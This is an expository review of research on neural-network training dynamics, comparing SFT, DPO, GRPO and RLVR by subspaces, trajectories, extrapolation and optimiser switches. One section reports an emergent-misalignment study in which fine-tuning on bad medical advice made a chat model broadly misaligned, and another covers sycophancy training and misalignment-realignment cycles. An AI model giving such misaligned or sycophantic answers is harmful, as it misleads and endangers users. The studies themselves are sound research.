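They trained 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, varying the architecture, optimiser, learning rate, batch size, weight decay, data augmentation and random seed. This gave 151,407 checkpoints. Three dimensions preserved 76% of the structure of the distances and 50 preserved 98%, by a measure they call explained stress. In a smaller experiment on ImageNet, three dimensions preserved 84%.

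The random-walk effect cannot produce this result. One long random walk would score about 92% in three dimensions on the same measure, but 2,296 independent walks from a shared start would move in nearly perpendicular directions and score less than 0.1%. The weights did behave more like independent walks. When Mao and colleagues ran PCA on the weights of one configuration with several initialisations, the variance explained by the top few components fell in proportion to the number of initialisations.

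Networks can lie on the same low-dimensional surface without following the same path. The three-dimensional map also captures most of the shortest path from ignorance to truth, which none of the networks followed. The distances between runs are better evidence that networks followed similar paths. Runs that reached zero training error formed two broad clusters, one of convolutional networks and one of fully connected and attention-based networks. Within each cluster, predictions at equal progress were about 0.1 apart on average. If each network had instead learned the images one at a time in its own random order, with progress measured as the share of images learned, the average distance would be $1.15/3 = 0.38$. The real networks' predictions were much closer, probably because they learned the same easy images early and the same hard ones late.

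The paths differed most by architecture, then by optimiser and batch size. Weight decay and data augmentation usually made little difference. A large residual network followed almost the same path as a small one but made more progress in the same number of steps. Networks that began elsewhere in prediction space, after training on random labels, soon joined the others. However, about 1,500 checkpoints from 370 runs lay well away from the shared surface, although they had the same 90% error as ignorance. Over half of these networks later reached zero training error.

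Networks that agree on the training images can still differ greatly on test images. The median training error was 0.0% for the large residual network and 1.5% for the fully connected one, but their median test errors were 9.6% and 39.7%. On test images, three dimensions preserved 63% of the structure, and the architectures followed more distinct paths than on training images. If two objectives both lead to the correct training labels, their predictions on the training images must eventually agree, so it is more useful to compare their predictions on new images.

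### The training method or the shared task

All these runs used the same labels and basic loss, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when the objective changes. Mao and colleagues suggest that the low dimension has two causes, the structure of typical datasets and the fact that the networks all start near ignorance. They tested these explanations on artificial data labeled by a random network. In one dataset, a few directions held most of the variation, as in real images, and in the other, all directions varied equally. For both kinds of data, ten dimensions preserved 87% of the structure when the networks started near ignorance and 85% when they started from ten different places. The low dimension therefore didn't require uneven data, but uneven data made runs from different starts converge quickly.

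Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, argue that the task is the main cause of the low dimensionality. Deep networks can fit even random labels, so a lack of flexibility cannot be what confines them to a few dimensions. Linear models trained on the same images traced a similar surface. An InPCA map computed from the linear models alone preserved the distances among all the models nearly as well as a map computed from all of them, though it fitted the deep networks less well.

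Linear regression shows how data can determine the path. Let $r_t$ be the list of prediction errors on the training examples after $t$ steps, and let $K$ be the matrix of dot products between the inputs, divided by the number of examples. Gradient descent with step size $\alpha$ gives

$$r_{t+1} = (I - \alpha K)\, r_t$$

Along an eigenvector of $K$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the error shrinks by a factor of $1 - \alpha\lambda$ at each step. If each eigenvalue is a factor of $e$ smaller than the last (1, 0.37, 0.14, 0.05 and so on) and $\alpha = 0.5$, the errors remaining along the first four eigenvectors after ten steps are 0.1%, 13%, 50% and 78%. The error has shrunk substantially along only a few directions, and the order in which it shrinks along them depends on the data. Mao and colleagues show that the runs spread over fewer dimensions when the eigenvalues fall faster, when the initial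 weights are small compared with the weights that generated the labels, and when training is shorter.

The objective enters the same equation through the weight it gives each example. If the loss multiplies each example's squared error by a weight, and $D$ is the diagonal matrix of these weights, the update becomes $r_{t+1} = (I - \alpha K D)\, r_t$. The directions and their speeds then depend on the example weights as well as on the data. SFT, DPO and GRPO weight answers differently, so two of them could follow different paths in prediction space even on the same answers. Similar paths under one loss are a useful baseline for comparing objectives but can't replace that comparison.

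### Following SFT and DPO inside a model

In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied the training objective. They trained the language model Llama-3.1-8B using SFT from the base model, DPO from the base model, and DPO from the SFT model. They studied repetition, in which the model gets stuck in a loop, and sycophancy, in which it goes along with a user's opinion. For each behaviour, they trained some models to show more of it ("up") and others to show less ("down").

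At every saved checkpoint, a sparse classifier picked out the neurons whose activity best predicted the behaviour. In the base model, it chose 26 for repetition and 92 for sycophancy. PCA on these neurons' activity then gave a subspace associated with the behaviour. Wang and colleagues compared each checkpoint's subspace with the base model's by averaging the squared cosines of the principal angles, so 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular:

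| Training | Repetition up | Repetition down | Sycophancy up | Sycophancy down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| DPO from base | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The average overlap was 0.745 for SFT and 0.939 for DPO from the base model. Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT tends to rewrite the internal geometry of a behaviour, while reward optimisation mostly reweights what is already there. All their reward-optimisation runs used DPO, so the result does not cover GRPO or other online methods.

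The intermediate checkpoints show that DPO kept the subspace close to the base model's throughout training, at least at the saved steps. In the run that increased sycophancy, for example, the overlap was 0.950 at step 6, 0.945 at step 30 and 0.938 at step 60. The endpoints alone could not have ruled out that DPO moved the subspace far away early in training and then brought it back. DPO after SFT, by contrast, started from an already displaced subspace and never returned to the base model's. But these curves measure only the distance from the base model, so two runs with the same curve could have moved in different directions.

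The difference between SFT and DPO is harder to attribute to the objective because SFT used a learning rate 20 times as high and ran for 100 to 600 steps, while DPO ran for 60. With Adam, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps gives a rough limit on how far a weight can move, and this product was 33 to 200 times as large for SFT. Every run used the same random seed.

DPO from the base model also barely changed the behaviours. The sycophancy score was 0.65 after SFT towards sycophancy and 0.33 after SFT away from it, but 0.47 and 0.44 for the corresponding DPO runs. The DPO model trained towards repetition repeated slightly less text than the one trained against it (0.40 versus 0.43), although it assigned repetitive answers a higher probability. A model whose behaviour has hardly changed would probably keep its internal geometry. A fairer comparison would stop SFT once it had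 changed the behaviour as much as DPO did.

DPO increased the average angle from the base subspace by 7.6 degrees when it started from the base model and by 7.7 degrees when it started from the SFT model. It therefore preserved the base geometry no better in the second stage than in the first, and its small total displacement in the first stage may only reflect a short run with small steps.

Part of the measured change may come from re-estimating the subspace at each checkpoint. At step 6, while the learning rate was still warming up, the runs for more and less sycophancy had the same overlap, 0.9498, and most of DPO's apparent movement had already appeared. For repetition, the DPO overlaps of 0.96 and 0.92 are exactly 24/25 and 23/25, and the average angles of 3.6 and 7.2 degrees match one or two perpendicular directions out of 25. This suggests the subspace had nearly as many dimensions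 as there were selected neurons, so the overlap mainly reflected how many neurons the classifier chose both times. A sparse classifier can swap one neuron for another that carries similar information even when the model has hardly changed.

"Rewriting" may also overstate what SFT does. After SFT on repetition, the base model's subspace still separated repetitive from ordinary text about 94% as well as the new subspace did. For sycophancy, the figures were 97% and 81%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that DPO from the base model usually caused only modest changes in how strongly the model used the old subspace. Their results therefore support the claim that DPO preserves the subspace more directly than the claim that DPO reweights it.

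### One degradation curve at different speeds

Comparing runs that have travelled different distances is also a problem when fine-tuning on a narrow task damages a model's other abilities. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tracks the loss on the narrow task and the model's broader performance during training. Both are measured directly, so plotting one against the other needs no projection.

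Under fixed training conditions, the runs fell onto one shared curve, a result the paper calls trajectory lock-in. Many stabilisers, methods meant to protect a model's other abilities, changed how fast a run moved along the curve but not the curve itself. Suppose that after 100 steps an ordinary run has a task loss of 0.5 and has lost 10 points on general tests, while a stabilised run has a task loss of 0.8 and has lost 4 points. If the ordinary run had also lost 4 points when its task loss was 0.8, the stabiliser has only slowed training down. As with progress in prediction space, runs have to be compared at equal task loss rather than at equal training time.

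The result depends on the training conditions staying fixed. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (2025) reports that a smaller learning rate greatly reduced the damage to general abilities while keeping performance on the target task comparable. The smaller rate may have changed the curve, or the run may have stopped earlier on the same curve, if target performance had already levelled off while the loss was still falling. In either case, the 20-fold difference in learning rate is a serious problem for the comparison between SFT and DPO above.

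*The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* also describes a "drift paradox", in which runs that move similar distances in parameter space end with very different general abilities. Curvature can explain this simply. Near a minimum of the loss on general tasks, moving a distance $s$ in a direction with curvature $\kappa$ raises that loss by about $\tfrac12\kappa s^2$. A move of length 1 therefore raises the loss by about 50 if the curvature is 100, but only by about 0.05 if it is 0.1. Consistent with this, the paper finds that leaving the shared curve requires turning the updates towards directions of lower curvature, which improved general performance at the same training performance. Two objectives that move a model equally far can therefore harm its general abilities by very different amounts, and the distance alone doesn't show this difference.

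### Similar activations, different features

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) shows how much a comparison of the same networks on the same inputs can depend on the measure used. Chopra fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, on logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. At intervals, Chopra compared each copy's internal activations on held-out examples with those of the original model. Their cosine similarity stayed at or above 0.96 at all three layers tested.

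Chopra then passed the same activations through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The autoencoder had learned its dictionary from the original model and stayed fixed throughout. For the inference task at layer 22, late in the network, the two measures were:

| Training examples | Cosine of activations | Cosine of sparse features |
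|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.971 | 0.740 |
| 800 | 0.966 | 0.678 |
| 1,200 | 0.963 | 0.637 |
| 1,600 | 0.962 | 0.602 |
| 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

The features changed much less at layer 7, where the final cosine was 0.874. On the other tasks, the features also changed more in the late layer.

Neither column gives the true amount of change. A cosine of 0.96 corresponds to an angle of 16 degrees, so the part of the new activation perpendicular to the old one is 28% as long as the new activation. Activations for different texts may also share a large common component, which would keep the cosine high whatever the model had learned. Comparisons of whole parameter vectors have the same problem because the vectors share the original weights.

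The sparse features exaggerate some small changes because the autoencoder sets any feature below a threshold to zero. Suppose two features have a strength of 1.02, the threshold is 1, and fine-tuning lowers one of them to 0.98. Before the threshold is applied, the cosine between the old and new pairs is 0.9998. Afterwards it is 0.71, because one feature is now zero. The autoencoder may also fit the fine-tuned model less well than the original model. The steady fall shows that the activations kept moving in ways that affected these features, but not that the model lost 44% of its original representation.

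Chopra used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for all four tasks, so the study compares tasks, not objectives. But anyone comparing SFT with DPO would face the same choice of measure, and could report that the same checkpoints are nearly identical or very different depending on which they chose. A useful baseline would be two SFT runs with different seeds, scored with both measures.

### Visible basins and hidden algorithms

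A network can also develop new internal structure while its loss seems to reflect something else. *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms*, an online essay, argues this using grokking, in which a network learns to answer new examples correctly long after it has memorised the training examples. People often imagine that such a network first settles into a basin for memorisation, then moves along the bottom and eventually enters a different basin for the general method.

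The essay rejects this picture, citing work by Neel Nanda and others, who reverse-engineered a network that had learned addition with remainders. Circuits for the general method began to form almost as soon as training started, while memorisation still determined nearly all of the output. The loss on new examples improved noticeably only once these circuits were almost right. The visible path down the landscape therefore mostly reflected memorisation, although the network was building both algorithms throughout.

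The essay suggests thinking of the loss as the sum of two basins. In a simple version, $a$ measures how much of the first algorithm is in place, $b$ does the same for the second, and

$$L = 50(a-1)^2 + \tfrac12(b-1)^2$$

Gradient flow from $(0, 0)$ changes $a$ and $b$ at the same time, but $a$ accounts for 99% of the initial loss. By the time the loss has fallen by 99%, $a$ has covered almost all of its distance and $b$ only about 3.5%. A contour map would show one steep descent. Two objectives that differed only in how they treated $b$ would look nearly the same on it, even if one later produced a network that relied on the second algorithm.

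Some commenters disagreed, and one cited *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* and a related paper as evidence that networks in the same basin work in similar ways. Another replied that this evidence concerns straight lines between networks. Curved low-loss paths can join networks that use different mechanisms, and training does not follow straight lines. On this reading, a shared valley on a contour map is not evidence of a shared mechanism, though a straight line without a barrier is some evidence of one.

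A commenter also objected that the network doesn't stay in one basin. They argued that each new piece of circuitry makes it a different algorithm, so it passes through dozens of basins before it finishes grokking. This commenter counts two networks as in the same basin only if internal symmetries can turn one into the other. Basins then correspond to algorithms by definition, but they aren't the basins people see on a loss plot, so the objection doesn't undermine the essay's warning about such plots.

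The essay is tentative about how far the warning applies to larger models, because the network that grokked had far more parameters than its task required, whereas large language models have few parameters for the amount they have to learn.

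## Experiments that alter the training run

Measurements of a finished run can show where its parameters went, but not whether they had to go there. Testing that requires altering the run, for example by preventing updates in some directions or changing the objective halfway through, and comparing the result with an unaltered run.

### Blocking the steepest directions

*Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) found that the gradient soon comes to lie almost entirely in the few directions in which the loss curves most strongly. There is one such direction for each class in the data, so ten for handwritten digits, and the subspace they span changes slowly. The paper suggested that learning might happen mostly inside this subspace.

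Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested the suggestion by confining a run to those directions. They trained a network with ordinary SGD, then continued the run in three copies. The first, Dom-SGD, applied only the part of each update inside the steep subspace, which they recalculated at every step. The second, Bulk-SGD, applied only the part perpendicular to the steep subspace, and the third continued with ordinary SGD.

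They made the switch once the steep part was, on a running average, more than 95% as long as the whole gradient. Dom-SGD should then make about 90% of SGD's progress at each step and Bulk-SGD about 10%, judging by the slope alone, because progress depends on the square of the length of the part each one follows. Instead, the loss stopped falling under Dom-SGD and eventually rose slowly, while under Bulk-SGD it fell as fast as under SGD.

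The result held for a fully connected network on handwritten digits, a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a small transformer on a sentence-classification task. The runs had not finished learning at the switch, when training accuracy was around 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer.

Song and colleagues explain the result with a valley that is steep across and gently sloping along its floor:

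$$L = \tfrac12\big(1000x^2 + y^2\big)$$

To imitate random batches, they add or subtract $100xy$ at random at each step. The steep coordinate $x$ quickly drops to almost zero, but the noise keeps pushing the point slightly off the valley floor. At $(0.01, 0.5)$, the gradient is $(10, 0.5)$, which points almost entirely across the valley. But 71% of the remaining loss comes from $y$, which movement across the valley cannot reduce. Dom-SGD keeps correcting small sideways errors and never moves down the valley.

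If noise causes the alignment, removing the noise should remove the alignment. When Song and colleagues switched from SGD to gradient descent on the full dataset, the share of the gradient in the steep directions fell to nearly zero almost immediately. When they switched back, it jumped to nearly 1. But the SGD and full-batch trajectories stayed close together, so the gradient at a single step can point in a very different direction from the run's overall movement.

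Large steps can produce the same alignment without noise, because the run bounces between the valley walls. The full-batch version of Dom-SGD also stalled in that case. With momentum or Adam, the updates no longer lie mainly in the steep subspace, but restricting them to that subspace still stopped the loss from falling.

To see what these optimisers do differently, Song and colleagues measured how far each one moved per unit of gradient in the two subspaces, averaged over the transformer's first 1,000 steps:

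| Optimiser | Steep subspace | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.007 | 0.083 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.033 | 0.467 |
| Adam | 0.0004 | 2.66 |

A simple calculation roughly reproduces the second row. With a carry-over fraction of 0.9, momentum multiplies a steady gradient by 10 and divides a gradient by 1.9 if its sign changes at every step. A starting value of 0.010 therefore becomes 0.100 for steady movement and about 0.005 for bouncing.

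The steep directions still matter for stability. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) used Bulk-SGD without an initial period of ordinary SGD, and training often diverged at larger learning rates. *BSFA* (2025) scaled the steep part of the update separately from the rest. Scaling the rest markedly changed how fast training converged. Scaling the steep part hardly affected speed, but making it smaller made training smoother. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) also bases its theoretical account on the difference in stability between the two subspaces.

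*Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) repeated the blocking experiment with several copies of a network that train separately and periodically average their weights. Again, the run stalled in the steep subspace and progressed normally outside it. The evidence from language-model pretraining is less direct, because it shows where the updates pointed but not what happens without them. *AMUSE* (2026) found that a large share of the gradient of a 124-million-parameter model lay in the 30 steepest directions, while the updates of the Muon optimiser lay mostly outside them.

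The blocking experiments also suggest that a plot along the steepest directions, which Chatzimichailidis and colleagues prefer over PCA, may show little of a run's progress.

### Extrapolating reinforcement learning along one direction

Work on language models seems to suggest the opposite, because a single direction can reproduce most of what training achieves in them. These models are trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. GRPO is a common RLVR algorithm.

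Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, trained three models on mathematics problems for 500 steps. For each weight matrix, they took the changes since the start of training, flattened each into a long list and found the one direction $v$ that best fits all the lists. Each checkpoint then has a single coordinate, which they fit with a straight line:

$$c_t = (\theta_t - \theta_0)\cdot v \approx at + b$$

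They extended this line to step 500 using only the first 75 or 100 steps, then built the predicted network. The table compares that network's accuracy on the MATH benchmark with the accuracy of the real run and of a simpler prediction, made from a straight line through two checkpoints in the full parameter space.

| Model | Before training | Real run | One direction, extrapolated | Two checkpoints, extrapolated |
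|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 71.5% | 71.6% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.0% | 85.5% | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.9% | 88.5% | 87.4% | 87.2% |

Wei and colleagues also cite the shape of the path as evidence, but a random walk would have nearly the same shape. In a representative matrix, the first direction held 81.4% of the variance in the top five directions, compared with about 84% for a long random walk measured from its start. They report that the straight line fits the coordinate with an $R^2$ above 0.98 for most matrices. The first coordinate of a random walk follows a quarter of a sine wave, which a straight line fits with an $R^2$ of 0.96.

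The successful extrapolation is much stronger evidence, because the past steps of a random walk don't predict its future ones. Extrapolating the walk would only add noise to the network.

Still, most of the improvement came early. For the smallest model, extrapolating from step 75 to step 100 gave 67.8%, or 84% of the full gain, and the next 400 extrapolated steps added only 3.8 points. Those 400 steps added 6 points for Qwen3-4B. Wei and colleagues tried four windows for each model, and the windows of 75 and 100 steps did best at step 500, so the match with the real run looks slightly better than it would for a window chosen in advance.

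Extrapolating further can severely degrade the model. With a 50-step window, the predicted Qwen3-8B scored 22.7% at step 1,000, far below its score before any training. A longer window fixed this for Qwen3-8B but made Qwen3-4B worse. *RISE* (2026) also found that extrapolation is safe only over a short range. It improved the model up to about 1.3 times the observed change, and this range shrank as the model converged.

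### Two meanings of "rank-1"

In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) report a similar-sounding result about a different object, the change to each weight matrix at one checkpoint. They kept only the largest component of the change's singular value decomposition and scaled it up to the length of the whole change. Across several models and reinforcement-learning algorithms, the resulting networks were on average 99% as accurate as the fully trained ones, while SFT needed many more components.

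Both papers call their approximation rank-1, but a straight training path doesn't imply that the change at each checkpoint is a rank-1 matrix, or vice versa. If a matrix has changed by $t$ times the identity matrix by step $t$, its path is straight, but the change has full rank and its largest rank-1 component accounts for only a small share of it. If the change is always a rank-1 matrix $uv^\top$ but the directions of $u$ and $v$ keep turning, the path is not straight.

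The 99% is also a ratio of accuracies, not the share of the improvement that the single piece recovers. By the same measure, the untrained Qwen3-4B in the table above would score 75%. A network with 99% of the trained model's accuracy would still have recovered about 96% of the gain. However, Cai and colleagues found that some other large pieces also produced substantial gains by themselves, so the improvement does not depend on one piece alone.

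*The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested both keeping and removing the main directions of the weight changes in models that control robots. On one set of tasks, the success rate was 42.8% before reinforcement learning and 69.6% with all of the changes to one group of modules. Keeping only the top four directions in each matrix gave 66.6%, and removing those four gave 22.6%. On five of six benchmarks, removing the top four left the model worse than before training.

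That drop below the starting level is a reason for caution about the removal test. The removed and remaining parts of the change developed together, so removing one produces a network that never occurred during training. Song and colleagues avoided this problem by blocking directions during training, so later steps could adjust.

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, dispute that the largest matrix piece evolves in a straight line. They fitted a line to the first ten checkpoints and used it to predict the next five. The prediction was poor for more than half of the parameters, and for some the $R^2$ was below −0.5, which is worse than predicting their average value. This result is compatible with the $R^2$ of 0.98 that Wei and colleagues report, because their figure is for a different kind of direction and measures how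 well a line fits the same checkpoints it was fitted to.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always end with a single dominant piece either. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) varied the weights on right and wrong answers and measured the change to the last layer, which turns the model's activations into scores for each token. The first piece of that change dominated early in every run. It gradually lost its dominance when the weights on right and wrong answers were balanced, but kept it when wrong answers had more weight.

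### Noise and straight paths

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, ran experiments on what causes individual weights to follow straight paths during training. In their main RLVR run, a straight line in time fitted over 70% of the weights with an $R^2$ above 0.7. For SFT from the same base model, the typical $R^2$ was about 0.4. A random walk in a single weight averages about 0.44, so the SFT weights look about as straight as random walks, while the RLVR weights look clearly straighter.

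Wang and colleagues ruled out several explanations for the straight paths by changing one setting at a time. The paths stayed straight when they raised the learning rate tenfold, replaced Adam with plain SGD, or skipped the SFT beforehand. They attribute the straight paths to noise in RLVR's rewards. A correct step in an answer can earn a penalty because of a later mistake, so only patterns that recur in many successful answers remain after averaging.

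The researchers could not easily make RLVR less noisy, so they made SFT noisier. Randomly disturbing the training signal for individual tokens raised the median $R^2$ from 0.426 to 0.582, and disturbing whole answers raised it to 0.568. Adding still more noise lowered $R^2$. Noise can therefore straighten a path, but in this experiment it closed less than half of the gap in $R^2$ between SFT and RLVR.

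Because the paths are straight, extrapolating along them can replace some of the training. In one schedule, Wang and colleagues alternated 20 steps of real training with 100 extrapolated ones. The model scored over 38% on AIME24, a set of competition math problems, after 180 real steps, while ordinary training took 1,100 steps to reach that score. Extrapolating without returning to real training eventually made the model worse.

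These results are compatible with the blocking experiments because the two kinds of study choose their directions differently. Song and colleagues chose the directions in which the loss curves most, while Wei and colleagues chose the direction in which the parameters moved most. In the valley above, once $x$ has settled, the steepest direction is $x$ but nearly all of the lasting movement is along $y$, so keeping only the main direction of movement would be the same as removing the steepest one. Determining whether the main direction of an RLVR run is also flat would require measuring the curvature along it.

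Wei and colleagues calculate a separate direction $v$ for each run, so a nearly straight run does not show that training with another objective would follow the same line.

### Removing a penalty partway through

Changing the objective during a run tests whether the network would stay where it is without the original objective. Researchers used this approach in a study of emergent misalignment presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. After they trained a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

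The researchers wanted a model that misbehaved only on medical questions, but this was hard to train. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't work. General misalignment still appeared when only a sixth of the examples were bad, and when they diluted the data enough to eliminate it, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

What worked was an added KL penalty, which keeps the model's answers on other subjects close to those of the original. The combined objective is

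$$L_{\text{medical}}(\theta) + \lambda\,K_{\text{other}}(\theta)$$

where $K_{\text{other}}$ measures the change in answers outside medicine and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general test questions. A weaker penalty could be deceptive. The model seemed to misbehave only on medical questions, but general misalignment appeared when the researchers scaled up the weight change.

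They then removed the penalty from the narrow model and continued training on the medical examples alone, and the model became generally misaligned again. This happened with both a small LoRA and a steering vector, which is a single list of numbers added to the model's activations.

Some movement after the switch was almost inevitable. At a minimum of the combined objective, the two gradients cancel:

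$$\nabla L_{\text{medical}} = -\lambda\,\nabla K_{\text{other}}$$

Unless both gradients are zero, removing the penalty leaves a slope in the medical loss, and training moves down it. The endpoint is informative because the model could have settled on another narrow solution with a lower medical loss, but it went to the general one.

Switching the objective during training shows directly whether training would leave the narrow solution. A contour plot of the two solutions couldn't show this, because the route might run through dimensions outside the plane, though it could show that they are far apart or that one has a lower loss. The switch also shows that stability depends on the objective, because the narrow solution is stable only with the penalty. Adding the penalty to a generally misaligned model eventually made it narrow.

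Two further tests help explain the preference. The general solution reached a lower loss on the medical training data with a smaller weight change, and its loss rose more slowly when the researchers added noise perpendicular to the solution. A possible reason is that a narrow model, unlike a generally misaligned one, must distinguish medical questions from others, and any uncertainty about this lowers the probability it gives to the bad answer.

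In the same study, three principal components held 79% of the variance of the steering-vector runs, and strengthening the penalty mainly suppressed the first. The three together were not enough to reproduce the misaligned behaviour, so some of what mattered lay in the remaining 21%, which a plot of these components leaves out. Labelling the first component "general misalignment" would therefore overstate what it captures.

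Switching experiments can also mislead if the switch changes more than the researcher intends. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) trained models on harmful data and then on good data. A handful of good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but most of that effect came from a difference in response length. After the experimenters evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

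### Switching the optimiser

Im and colleagues, whose plots of five optimisers appeared earlier, also switched optimisers a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through training. They trained image classifiers for 200 epochs and switched between Adam and SGD, and between Adam and Adadelta, in both directions. Within a few epochs of each switch, the training accuracy moved to the level typical of the new optimiser.

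Switching optimisers during a run also changed the distance from the starting weights. On one of these networks, Adam normally ends farther from the start than SGD does, and a run that switched from Adam to SGD moved back towards the start. If SGD merely took smaller steps, the run would have slowed down and stayed far away. The typical distance therefore depends on the current optimiser and its settings, and not only on how far the run has already gone. Plotting finished runs of each optimiser side by side could not have distinguished this explanation from SGD merely taking smaller steps.

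Im and colleagues point out that the initial weights were so small that distance from the start is almost the same as the length of the weight vector. For these networks, that length may have little effect on the function. They use batch normalisation, which cancels any rescaling of the weights feeding into it. The loss gradient is then perpendicular to those weights, and a plain gradient step can only lengthen them, because

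$$|w - hg|^2 = |w|^2 + h^2|g|^2$$

The trajectory probably returned for another reason, such as weight decay. The learning rate also changed at the switch, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the update rule.

When Im and colleagues switched optimisers three-quarters of the way through training, a straight line from the resulting network to one trained with a single optimiser throughout still crossed a region of higher loss. They take this as a sign that the choice of solution is still open late in training. A barrier after such a late switch is more interesting than one between runs that differ from the first step, because Kwok and colleagues found that only large disturbances produced barriers after the halfway point. But a sudden change of optimiser and learning rate may be large enough to count. A useful comparison would be a run that kept the same optimiser and received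 an equally large random push.

### From SFT to GRPO in small steps

SFT and GRPO differ in several ways at once, so a direct comparison cannot show which difference matters. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, placed two intermediate methods between them:

| Method | Answers | Weights if one of four answers is right |
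|---|---|---|
| SFT | Reference answers from the dataset | 1 for the reference answer |
| RFT | The model's own, sampled in advance | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| RFT-B | The same answers as RFT | 0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 |
| GRPO | Sampled from the model as it changes | As in RFT-B, with limits on each update |

RFT stands for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains only on correct answers. RFT-B subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. This version of GRPO has no KL penalty and does not divide by the group's standard deviation.

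Liu and colleagues trained eight Llama and Qwen models, with one to seven billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems. They used rank-16 LoRA and four learning rates, each ten times the last, from 0.000005 to 0.005. For each model and learning rate, all four methods used the same questions, batch size and optimiser settings.

They tracked the effective rank of the LoRA change, which measures how evenly the change is spread over its available directions. Their formula uses squared singular values, so their results can't be compared directly with those of Nikolich and colleagues. For singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1, squaring lowers the effective rank from 2.2 to 1.2. They also measured how fast the subspaces rotated by averaging the squared cosines of the principal angles between the subspace at step 5 and the subspace at each later step.

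With GRPO and RFT-B, the effective rank fell at every learning rate. With SFT and RFT, it fell at the lowest and highest rates, but at the two middle rates it began to rise after about 25 steps. For models that benefited from SFT, these middle rates also gave the best SFT accuracy.

The methods fell into the same two groups when compared by rotation. At low learning rates, the output directions turned much faster with GRPO and RFT-B than with SFT and RFT, and the gap narrowed as the learning rate increased. The output directions turned more than the input directions because one of LoRA's two matrices starts with random values and the other starts at zero. When Liu and colleagues swapped which matrix started at zero, the input directions turned more.

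Both contrasts therefore appear between RFT and RFT-B. Replacing reference answers with the model's own did not produce them, and they did not require online sampling or GRPO's other features. This is stronger evidence about the cause than a comparison of finished SFT and GRPO models, because RFT and RFT-B use the same answers and differ only in the weights.

It does not contradict Nikolich and colleagues, who attributed the nearly perpendicular weight changes of GRPO and SFT to GRPO's online sampling. Liu and colleagues measured how concentrated each weight change was and how fast it rotated, but not the angle between different methods' changes. RFT-B's weight change could therefore resemble GRPO's on both measures and still point in a different direction.

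### What subtracting the average changes

Subtracting the group average pushes the model away from wrong answers, which RFT ignores. It also removes any question whose answers are all correct, whereas RFT gives each of those answers a weight of 1. Training a version of RFT that leaves out these questions would help to separate the two effects.

At the very start, however, RFT and RFT-B point in the same direction on average. Suppose a group contains $G$ answers sampled from the current model $\pi$, each with reward $r$, and $\bar r$ is the group's average. Then

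$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi\big] = \Big(1-\frac1G\Big)\,\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla\log\pi\big]$$

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so $\nabla\log\pi$ averages to zero. With four answers per group, the average gradient of RFT-B therefore points in the same direction as RFT's and is three-quarters as large. Comparing average gradients at the start of training would not have revealed the contrast between the two methods, which must come from random variation around the average or from later steps, when the model has changed and the answers sampled in advance no longer represent it.

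Liu and colleagues propose a mechanism in which random variation plays a central part. They analyse a simplified regression model that learns from pairs of related examples, each pair standing for two answers to the same question. If the errors on a pair are $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, subtracting their average changes the loss as follows:

$$\tfrac14\big(\varepsilon_1^2 + \varepsilon_2^2\big) \;\longrightarrow\; \tfrac18\big(\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2\big)^2$$

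Errors of 3 and 1 give a loss of 2.5 before the subtraction and 0.5 after it. The new loss depends only on how the two answers differ.

In this model, fitting the task lowers the effective rank by strengthening the directions that already respond most, which concentrates the change. Gradient noise raises the effective rank by spreading the change out. The first effect is proportional to the learning rate and the second to its square, so without subtraction the effective rank falls at a low learning rate and rises at a higher one.

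Subtraction weakens the spreading effect more than the concentrating one. The amount of each signal that remains depends on the correlations within a pair. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.8 along directions the model has already learned and −0.5 along newly useful ones, subtraction keeps 18% of the squared error linked to the familiar directions and 70% of that linked to the new ones. The differences between answers continue to drive the fitting, while much of the noise from irrelevant directions disappears. The effective rank then falls at both rates.

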